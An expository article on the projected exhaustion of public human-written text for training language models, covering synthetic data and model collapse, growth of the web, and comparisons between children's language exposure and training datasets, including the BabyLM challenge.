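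Experiments with language models fit the theory of collapse only loosely. *No Model Required* (2026) put an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through six generations of fine-tuning. The variety of the model's text fell rapidly without filtering and more slowly when a filter selected the training text. Kang and colleagues studied a single generation of pretraining and saw no deterioration from mixing in rewritten web text, but textbooks that a model had written from outlines raised the loss in many cases, much as the theory predicts.

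Their largest models had 3 billion parameters, and their longest runs used 200 billion tokens, a hundredth of Nemotron 3 Ultra's total. They also found that a high share of synthetic text hurt larger models more. This agrees with the theory in *Strong Model Collapse* and makes it risky to extrapolate from small models.

A model can perform well even when nearly half its training text is synthetic, as Nemotron 3 Ultra's was. Before fine-tuning for use as an assistant, it scored 79 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, compared with 69 percent for Kimi K2. But NVIDIA did not train a version on human text alone for comparison, and it generated some of the synthetic questions from the training sections of public benchmarks. In a separate test, adding such questions raised a model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9 percent.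 High scores may therefore partly reflect practice with similar questions.

DeepSeek has been more cautious about machine-written text from the web. *DeepSeek-V4* reports filtering out pages that programs had generated in bulk, because of the risk of model collapse. This is consistent with NVIDIA's approach, since a developer can check text it generates itself but knows little about how other people's web pages were made.

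## Dataset growth compared with growth in the stock of human text

The largest training datasets have grown by a factor of two or more a year over the long run, while the stock of public human text probably grows by about 5 percent a year. DeepSeek used a dataset of 33 trillion tokens in 2026. If datasets grew 2.4-fold each year from that size, they would match the usable stock in a little under three years. At 1.5-fold growth, this would take more than six years. The stock's growth rate has little effect on either estimate. Once datasets matched the stock, developers would have little human text left to add, although they could still train on the same text again.

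The stock of human text is all publicly available text written by people, whether or not anyone has trained a model on it. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues put Common Crawl at about 130 trillion tokens and the web pages in Google's index at about 510 trillion. They estimated the effective stock for training at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure excludes text too poor to train on but counts good text more than once because developers can train on it repeatedly, so it is comparable with the total tokens used in training, including repeats, rather than the distinct tokens in a dataset.

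### How fast the stock grows

The stock's growth rate is the amount of text people publish in a year divided by the amount that already exists. If people publish the same amount every year, this rate falls as the stock grows. After 20 such years, the next year's text would add 5 percent. By Villalobos and colleagues' figures, Reddit held about seven years' worth of posts at its 2020 pace, so one more year at that pace would have added about 14 percent.

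The 2022 version of *Will we run out of data?* modelled new text as the world's population, times the share of people online, times a constant amount of writing per user. The share of people online follows an S-shaped curve that passed its steepest point around 2016, so the fastest growth in users is over. Combined with several other models, this gave growth in the stock of text of 7 percent a year, with an interval of 6 to 17 percent, slowing to 1 percent by 2100. For books, papers and other professional writing, it assumed growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, in line with the world economy. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, was still using the 7 percent figure in April 2024, when Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast* compared it with growth in training data of 200 percent a year, which is a tripling.

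The 2024 version lowered the range to between 0 and 10 percent, using more direct evidence about the web:

| Evidence | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Internet users | up 2 to 4% |
| Text per page | up 2 to 4% |
| Links that stop working (link rot) | 2 to 16% of links |
| Pages in Google's index | no clear trend |

A nine-year study estimated the size of Google's index from search result counts. For example, if a word appears on one in a thousand pages in a sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The estimates fluctuated around a stable average.

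Villalobos and colleagues found this surprising because the numbers of internet users and Wikipedia pages were both growing. They suggested that link rot might cancel out new pages, that Google might limit the size of its index to save money, or that the estimates might miss growth outside Western countries, where most new users live. If either of the last two explanations is right, the web is growing faster than the index.

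If the number of pages stayed constant, longer pages would make the stock of text grow by 2 to 4 percent a year. If the number of pages also rose as fast as the number of users, the stock would grow by 4 to 8 percent a year. Kim and colleagues use a growth rate of 3 percent a year for the stock, compared with fourfold yearly growth in pretraining compute.

Common Crawl's archive has grown faster than that. In 2024 Common Crawl reported annual growth of about 11 percent. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, 0.7 billion of them at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Twelve such crawls would add 8.4 billion addresses, or 11 percent of the 75 billion that Villalobos and colleagues counted in 2024. Archives and developers can keep copies of pages that later disappear, so their collections can outgrow the live web. But a page at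 a new address may be years old, or a copy of another page, so 11 percent probably overstates the growth in human writing.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, a 2025 paper, describes the growth shown in Common Crawl's statistics as roughly linear. Individual crawls show no sign of faster growth. The July 2020 crawl found 1.1 billion new addresses among 3.14 billion pages. The August 2026 crawl found fewer new addresses, though they made up about the same proportion of its pages.

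### The time until a dataset matches the stock

Suppose that the dataset grows by a factor g each year and the stock by a factor s. The ratio of dataset to stock then grows by g/s each year, and the time it takes to grow k-fold is

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln (g/s)}$$

If the stock of human text grows 5 percent a year, the 300 trillion tokens of 2024 would become about 330 trillion in 2026, ten times the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, they would close that tenfold gap in ln(10)/ln(2.4/1.05), or 2.8 years. The table gives the time for three rates of dataset growth: the 1.5-fold pace between Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the two main estimates of the long-run trend. The last column shows how much sooner the dataset would match a stock growing 5 percent a year if developers also made a one-time switch to five times as many tokens per parameter.

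| Dataset growth per year | Years if the stock is constant | Years if it grows 5% | Years if it grows 10% | Years saved by the one-time switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| 2.4 times | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.7 times | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

If the stock grows 5 percent a year, raising dataset growth from 1.5 to 3.7 times a year brings forward the date when datasets match the stock by more than four and a half years. Raising the stock's growth from zero to 10 percent a year delays that date by only four months at the middle rate of dataset growth, and by less than two years at the slowest. Villalobos and colleagues also found that the stock's growth had little effect on their forecast. The weak evidence for the 5 percent figure is therefore a minor problem.

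At fixed compute, training on five times as many tokens per parameter multiplies the token count by √5, or about 2.2. The full increase applies only if this is added to existing overtraining, some of which is already reflected in DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens.

If the largest dataset grows from April 2026 at the slowest, middle or fastest of the three rates, it would match the stock in late 2032, early 2029 or early 2028, respectively. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032, so only the slowest rate gives a date at the end of their range. But the largest disclosed text-only total has not risen since Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025. If datasets stopped growing, the gap would slowly widen and they would never match the stock.

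Uncertainty about the size of the stock of human text matters more than uncertainty about its growth. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, they would reach the size of the stock in 1.5 years at the low end of the interval (100 trillion tokens in 2024) and in 4.2 years at the high end (1,000 trillion).

A related measure starts from the computing budget instead of from existing datasets. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) divides the available human text by the compute-optimal token count:

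$$\alpha = \frac{\text{available human text}}{\text{compute-optimal tokens}}$$

When α falls below 1, a compute-optimal run needs more text than exists. The paper projects an α of about 0.1 for a run with 100 times today's compute, which would need ten times as much data. This projection assumes that the available text is just enough for a run today. If a frontier run today needs about 100 trillion tokens, as growth in compute since GPT-3 implies, an effective stock of 330 trillion tokens gives an α of about 3, which would fall to about a third with 100 times the compute. On this estimate, text is not yet scarce for the largest developers, but it could be within two years if compute keeps growing fivefold annually.

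### What it means to use the stock

Text remains available after a developer trains on it, so other developers can use it too. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate, compared the demand for text to a "literal gold rush" that depletes a natural resource, according to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024), but the comparison is misleading in this respect. Ten companies that each train on 30 trillion tokens have not used up 300 trillion, especially since many of them start from the same Common Crawl pages. Each company can also train its next model on the same text.

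Villalobos and colleagues measure how much of the stock of human text is used by the size of the largest dataset for a single training run, rather than by the sum of all datasets. The stock is fully used when one run reaches the limit of the effective stock, which includes useful repeats. A larger run would then have to repeat text beyond the point where repetition works well, or add text from other sources.

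Many published token counts include machine-written text, so dividing them by the stock of human text also overstates how much of that stock a run used. Nemotron 3 Ultra's 20 trillion tokens equal about 6 percent of an effective stock of 330 trillion, but at most 10.7 trillion of them were human-written, or about 3 percent of the stock.

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that language models would exhaust high-quality text around the middle of 2024. It estimated that stock at about 9 trillion words, half of it from books, papers and other selected sources. Llama 3's training dataset passed this total in April 2024, close to the projected date, with 15 trillion tokens, or 11 to 12 trillion words. Datasets kept growing past the estimated limit because carefully filtered web pages worked as well as the selected sources, and because developers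 could repeat text. In the 2024 estimate, these two findings raised the usable stock from about 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens, equal to about 70 years of growth at 5 percent a year.

Even if the stock of text stopped growing, models could improve for a time, because developers could make them larger while training them on the same data. In the Chinchilla formula, this reduces the size penalty but leaves the data penalty unchanged. The two penalties are about equal for a compute-optimal model, so making the model very large could remove about half of its loss above the minimum. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a compute-optimal run would need 56 times the compute, and correspondingly more text, to achieve the same reduction. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this approach could match up to a 100-fold increase in compute-optimal training, after which progress would need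 other sources of data or better methods.

### Machine-written pages and lost contributors

The stock includes only human writing, so its growth depends on who writes new web pages as well as how many there are. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They ran two detectors of machine-written text and corrected for the detectors' error rates using pages from before 2022 and texts of known origin. In August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

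At that pace, the share of pages without machine-written text fell from about 84 to 76 percent in the last year. The total number of pages would have had to grow by 11 percent to keep the number of such pages constant. If the total grew by 5 percent, their number fell by about 5 percent. The stock of human text did not necessarily shrink, since archives keep older pages and a page that a model edited may still be mostly a person's work. But these figures suggest that growth of the web is now a poor measure of growth in human writing.

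Visokay and colleagues found machine-written text on 27.5 percent of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, compared with 11.6 percent of pages from the most connected ones. They also found less of it on government and university sites than on commercial ones. The supply of human text from well-known sources may therefore be less affected than the average suggests.

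People may also write less in public when they can ask a model instead. Monthly questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell from a peak of more than 200,000 to fewer than 50,000 two years after ChatGPT's release, according to *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The effect on the total stock is tiny, since RedPajama's count for the whole Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow, was only 20 billion tokens. The decline matters more when a model's training data must include current answers about new software.

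### Blocked sites and newly digitised text

Blocking crawlers reduces the amount of text that developers can collect, but not the amount that people write. Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received from publishers. In *Internet Archive vs Common Crawl vs web archive*, an article for the data company Bright Data, Tripathi found that a 2026 crawl held no articles from several major news sites, including the *Guardian*. It held only their robots.txt files, which list what crawlers may visit.

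Common Crawl's monthly crawls also shrank, from 2.61 billion pages in October 2025 to 2.16 billion in October 2026. Blocking by websites may have contributed, but Common Crawl attributes changes in crawl size to the supply of starting addresses, its schedule for revisiting pages and operating problems. The decline is therefore not evidence that the web itself shrank.

If blocking made half the effective stock unavailable, a dataset growing 2.4-fold a year would match the remainder only ten months sooner. Doubling the stock would delay the match by the same ten months, but scanning old books would add far less. AI companies have been ordering between 1,000 and a million second-hand books at a time, according to *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 Chinese technology article from 钛媒体. At about 130,000 tokens per book, a million books hold 130 billion tokens, or 0.04 percent of the effective stock. Adding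 5 percent to the stock would take more than 100 million books. Old books may still be worth buying and scanning for their quality and length.

Private messages are a much larger source. Meta's messaging apps carried about 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which Villalobos and colleagues convert to 165 trillion tokens a year. They seem to have multiplied the number of words by 0.8 instead of dividing by it. Dividing gives about 260 trillion tokens, twice the size of Common Crawl. People therefore write far more each year than the slow growth of the public stock suggests. Villalobos and colleagues leave private messages out of the stock because they expect that legal obstacles and competition between the companies that hold the messages will prevent large-scale use.

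## Training data compared with human language exposure

A typical child hears between 4 and 5 million words a year, or about 60 million by the age of 13. A dataset of 30 trillion tokens holds nearly 400,000 times as many words. Researchers often cite this gap as evidence that language models learn inefficiently, but models also learn far more facts and languages than any child, which weakens that evidence. In BabyLM, a yearly competition, small models trained on 100 million words have come within a few points of human scores on a grammar test, but they learned very little about the world.

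### Counting the words a child hears

The best-known estimate of how many words children hear comes from the American psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley. They visited 42 families for an hour a month until the children turned three, and transcribed what everyone said. *The Early Catastrophe*, their summary in the American Federation of Teachers' magazine, gives averages of 616 words an hour for children in families on welfare, 1,251 in working-class families and 2,153 in professional families. They assumed a 14-hour waking day, or about 5,200 hours a year, which gives 3.2, 6.5 and 11.2 million words a year. By age four, the top and bottom groups would differ by about 32 million words, which is where the phrase "30-million-word gap" comes from.

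These figures are large extrapolations from a small sample. Only six of the families were on welfare, an observer sat in the room, and most visits took place in the early evening, when families talk a lot.

In 2017, Gilkerson and colleagues published counts from whole days instead. Children in 329 families around Denver wore a small recorder in a pocket, and software estimated how many words adults spoke near them. Across 3,213 recordings of 12 hours each, families averaged about 12,700 words a day, or 4.6 million a year. The average was 11,400 words a day where the mother had not finished high school and 14,800 where she had a college degree. That difference comes to about 5 million words by age four, a sixth of the 30 million that Hart and Risley estimated. The most and least talkative 2 percent of families did differ by about 30 million words over four years.

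*Growing Up in a Digital World* reports a higher average, 17,267 adult words a day, for 84 two-year-olds recorded with the same system. The range was 4,228 to 34,418, or 1.5 to 12.6 million words a year if every day were alike. The software excludes television, other children, and speech that overlaps or is too faint, so its counts probably somewhat understate the total language within earshot.

### Overheard speech

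Much of the argument over Hart and Risley's word gap is about which words to count. In *Reexamining the Verbal Environments of Children From Different Socioeconomic Backgrounds*, Sperry, Sperry and Miller (2019) used home observations of 42 children in five American communities. They counted speech to the child from the main caregiver, then from the whole family, and finally all the talk the child could hear. The class gap disappeared with the wider counts. Replying to critics in *Language Does Matter*, Sperry, Sperry and Miller (2018) stress that even the narrowest count contradicts Hart and Risley. Main caregivers in low-income Black families in the rural South addressed 1,838 words an hour to their children, three times the rate in Hart and Risley's welfare group.

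The critics, led by Roberta Golinkoff, argued that direct back-and-forth conversation matters most for learning. Sperry and colleagues concede that they had no professional families to compare and did not measure the children's later language. Much of the dispute comes from which speech researchers count. Dailey and Bergelson (2021) combined the results of many studies and found a large difference between social classes, though far below 30 million words, in studies that counted only speech addressed to the child, and no difference in studies that counted all speech.

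The wider count is the better match for a training dataset, whose total includes every token whether or not the model learns from it. Counting only speech addressed to children would make the gap with models larger, and in some societies much larger. *Cross linguistic examination of young childrens everyday language experiences* cites work by Laura Shneidman that found an almost tenfold difference between settings in the share of speech that adults address to children. Children learn to talk in all of these settings, so they may need far fewer words than an average American child hears.

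### From a year to a lifetime

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses Gilkerson's recordings to estimate that a child encounters 2 to 7 million words a year, and less than 100 million by age 13. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a wider range of 100,000 to a million words a month, or 1.2 to 12 million a year. At Frank's upper bound, which is close to the rate in Hart and Risley's professional families, a child would pass 100 million words before turning nine.

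Reading makes up more of a person's language exposure as they get older. Frank assumes that a keen reader reads two or three 100,000-word books a week, or about 13 million words a year, which is slightly more than the upper bound for speech. The table below uses that rate for the high case and one book a week for the middle case, both from age 10. It converts 30 trillion tokens into 22.5 trillion words, at 0.75 words per token.

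| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech heard per year | 1.2 million | 4.6 million | 12 million |
| Words read per year | none | 5.2 million | 13 million |
| Speech heard by age 10 | 12 million | 46 million | 120 million |
| Speech heard by age 13 | 16 million | 60 million | 156 million |
| Speech and reading by age 80 | 96 million | 740 million | 1.9 billion |
| Dataset as a multiple of the total at 10 | 1.9 million | 480,000 | 190,000 |
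| Dataset as a multiple of the total at 13 | 1.4 million | 370,000 | 140,000 |
| Dataset as a multiple of the total at 80 | 230,000 | 31,000 | 12,000 |

The lifetime figures are the least certain, because Gilkerson's counts stop at age four and the lifetime totals are calculated by assuming that people hear speech at the same rate all their lives. Three hours of television a day at 150 words a minute would add almost 10 million words a year, doubling the middle lifetime total. Even so, a person is unlikely to encounter more than a few billion words in a lifetime.

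### How the gap has widened

Frank compared people with GPT-3 and Chinchilla and put the gap in language exposure at three to five orders of magnitude. In that comparison, a literate 20-year-old had encountered up to 400 million words, and a five-year-old in a quiet home about 6 million. A dataset of 22.5 trillion words is 56,000 times the first figure and nearly 4 million times the second, or about 4.7 and 6.6 orders of magnitude larger. Children's exposure to language has not changed, so the gap grows as fast as datasets do.

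Popular comparisons go out of date quickly as datasets grow. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* says that a human learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 4.6 million words a year, that is about 420 billion words, close to the amount of text OpenAI collected for GPT-3. Hearing 22.5 trillion words at the same rate would take almost 5 million years.

The ratio also counts every token as ordinary language, although a large part of a modern dataset is code, mathematics or machine-written text. If only half of the tokens were comparable with what people hear and read, every multiple in the table would halve, but the gap would still be large.

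### Whether the gap shows inefficient learning

The argument that language models learn less efficiently than children assumes that people become fluent on fewer than about 100 million words and that models need trillions. This ratio is not enough on its own, so the argument also assumes that both learn from the same kind of input, start with no knowledge and end up with the same abilities. If all of these assumptions are true, a model must learn less from each word than a child does.

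Children speak in complex sentences long before they have heard 100 million words. By Frank's low estimate, some do so after hearing fewer than 10 million.

Language models may not need trillions of tokens. A token count measures how much text a developer used, not how much the model needed, and developers often add text so that a smaller, cheaper model can reach the same quality. Still, the usual training method works poorly with only as many words as a child encounters. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to DeepMind's experiments, even a model of unlimited size would have a loss of about 4.0 after one pass over 100 million words, twice Chinchilla's loss. This is a long extrapolation, since the smallest datasets in those experiments had about 5 billion tokens.

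A child sees and handles the things that people talk about, and adults simplify their speech and respond to what the child says. A model is pretrained on text that strangers wrote for other purposes. Frank lists sensory experience and social interaction as possible explanations for the data gap.

Sight alone can't be the explanation, though. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) notes that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although researchers have linked seeing with faster learning. The organisers let participants train on unlimited images along with 100 million words, but none of the three teams that tried this beat the organisers' simple models. That result may reflect the limits of current methods for combining images and text more than the value of seeing. The models also couldn't act on anything or ask questions.

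Newborns also have some innate basis for learning. Frank describes one theory that infants are born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, and another that the brain's structure leads them to it quickly. The human genome is too small to store the missing text, since its roughly 3 billion base pairs hold 750 megabytes at two bits each, while 30 trillion tokens of English take up about 120 terabytes. But a small amount of the right innate structure could greatly reduce the amount of text a learner needs. If so, part of the child's advantage comes from a better starting point, and the comparison doesn't show how good either learning process is.

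Children and large models differ most in their abilities. A large model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on law, chemistry and medieval history, which nobody learns to do from 60 million words of family conversation. Frank points out that researchers also test the two differently, usually giving children simple tasks with a lot of help and models complex reasoning problems.

These objections do not refute the narrower claim that a child learns more about language and everyday life from each word than a model does with the usual training. Coverage in 2026, such as Wilkins's *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, still describes babies as much more efficient learners. It is a separate question whether a network could do better with different training. This is easiest to test on grammar, which children master without knowing many facts. *Large Language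 Models Demonstrate the Potential of Statistical Learning in Language* (2023) proposes using language models to find out how much language anyone could learn from input alone. A model trained on trillions of words cannot show how much children could learn this way, because they never get that much input. Wilcox (2025) and the other BabyLM organisers therefore argue for models that learn from human-scale data.

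### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge has run every year since 2023. Participants in the Strict track may train on at most 100 million words. The limit in the Strict-Small track is 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. In the first round everyone used the same text, of which 56 percent was transcribed or scripted speech. Speech from adults to children made up only 5 percent of the text, because few transcripts of it were available.

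The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks for which participants fine-tune their models. EWoK, which the organisers added in 2024, compares probabilities as BLiMP does, but tests basic knowledge of the world.

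| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT (2023 winner) | 10 million words | 80 | 74 | not tested |
| ELC-BERT (2023 winner) | 100 million words | 85 | 78 | not tested |
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | 10 million words | 81.2 | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | 100 million words | 86.1 | 81.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 70B (for comparison) | 2 trillion tokens | 84 | 84 | not tested |

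Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel built both winning models. ELC-BERT learns by filling in hidden words from the words on either side. GPT-BERT does this and also predicts the next word, with about seven hidden-word examples for each next-word example. GPT-BERT's BLiMP score is 2.5 points below the human score.

On BLiMP, ELC-BERT matched a model trained on about 15,000 times as many words. Training on ten times as much text raised each winner's score by only about five points, so most of what the test measures could be learned from 10 million words.

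ELC-BERT also beat Llama 2 on the organisers' overall score, by 74 to 71, but that result is less impressive because the lead came from a third test, which measures whether a model relies more on grammatical rules than on superficial patterns such as the presence of the word "the". Llama 2 was six points ahead on GLUE, even though ELC-BERT was fine-tuned and Llama 2 was only given examples in its prompt. The organisers had also removed every test item containing a word that was very rare in the 10-million-word corpus, which hid much of Llama 2's advantage in vocabulary.

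Models scored much lower on EWoK than on grammar. Most models in 2024 scored close to 50 percent, and GPT-BERT's 58.4 was the highest. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the training text may not contain the knowledge that EWoK tests, or that current models learn patterns of language more easily than relations between things. A child who has heard the same number of words knows a good deal about how objects and people behave, and presumably learned most of it by living among them. This supports the view that differences in input explain part of the gap between children and models.

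### The limits of the BabyLM results

The first two rounds limited the number of distinct words but not the number of passes over them. The 2023 winners trained on the same text a great many times, whereas a child hears a conversation once. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues found that models with more training compute reliably scored higher. Some participants that year also used stories and paraphrases written by GPT-4, so their models benefited indirectly from GPT-4's far larger training dataset.

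A model that scores well on grammar tests is not necessarily childlike. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* describes an attempt to simulate children's limits by restricting GPT-2's design and training data. As the title states, the resulting language did not resemble a child's. A team in the first BabyLM round found that higher benchmark scores were not associated with better predictions of human reading and processing.

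Methods that imitate how children learn have mostly failed. Many participants tried curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy text before harder text, but few benefited. In 2024, entries that built in assumptions from linguistics tended to score lower. Changes to the training task, the network design and the choice of text worked better. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes one exception, a curriculum that helped in several languages. It hides nouns and verbs first and other kinds of words later.

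Later rounds have stricter rules and new tracks. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the standard tracks allow at most 10 passes over the training data, and that the 2025 round ranked models separately on language tasks and on similarity to humans. Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser won the 10-million-word ranking for language tasks with a model that changes which words it hides as training goes on. In one of the newer tracks, a small model learns by interacting with a larger one, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

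*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for the fourth round, extends the challenge beyond English. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) had already collected child-scale text in other languages. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate competition for Chinese, run by other researchers. English has a fairly fixed word order and few word endings, so results in other languages will show whether 100 million words are enough to learn the grammar of languages in general.

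### Models trained on one child's surroundings

BabyLM's text is still a mixture of film subtitles, books and encyclopedia articles rather than a record of what a child heard. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University instead used video from a camera worn on one baby's head. They trained a simple neural network on still frames paired with transcripts of what people were saying at the time, and it learned to connect some words with the objects they name.

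Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* reports that the transcripts contain 250,000 different words, which must mean 250,000 words in total, since few adults know so many. A child in Gilkerson's study would hear that many words in about 20 days. Vong stressed that the network had no built-in knowledge of language, so at least some word meanings can be learned from very little speech when the learner can see what people are talking about. But naming visible objects is the easiest part of learning a language, and the network learned nothing like a whole language. In Scientific American, Vong says that people learn language from orders of magnitude less information than large language models do.

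*Baby Scale* takes the same approach with more children, training separate models on the language individual children heard. Comparing these models could show how much the result depends on what a particular family says.

The shortage of transcripts limits all of this work. Bergelson and colleagues (2023) assembled more than 40,000 hours of audio from 1,001 young children on six continents to study how much children speak. At the Denver rate of about 1,060 adult words an hour, the collection would contain about 42 million adult words, fewer than an average child hears by age 10.
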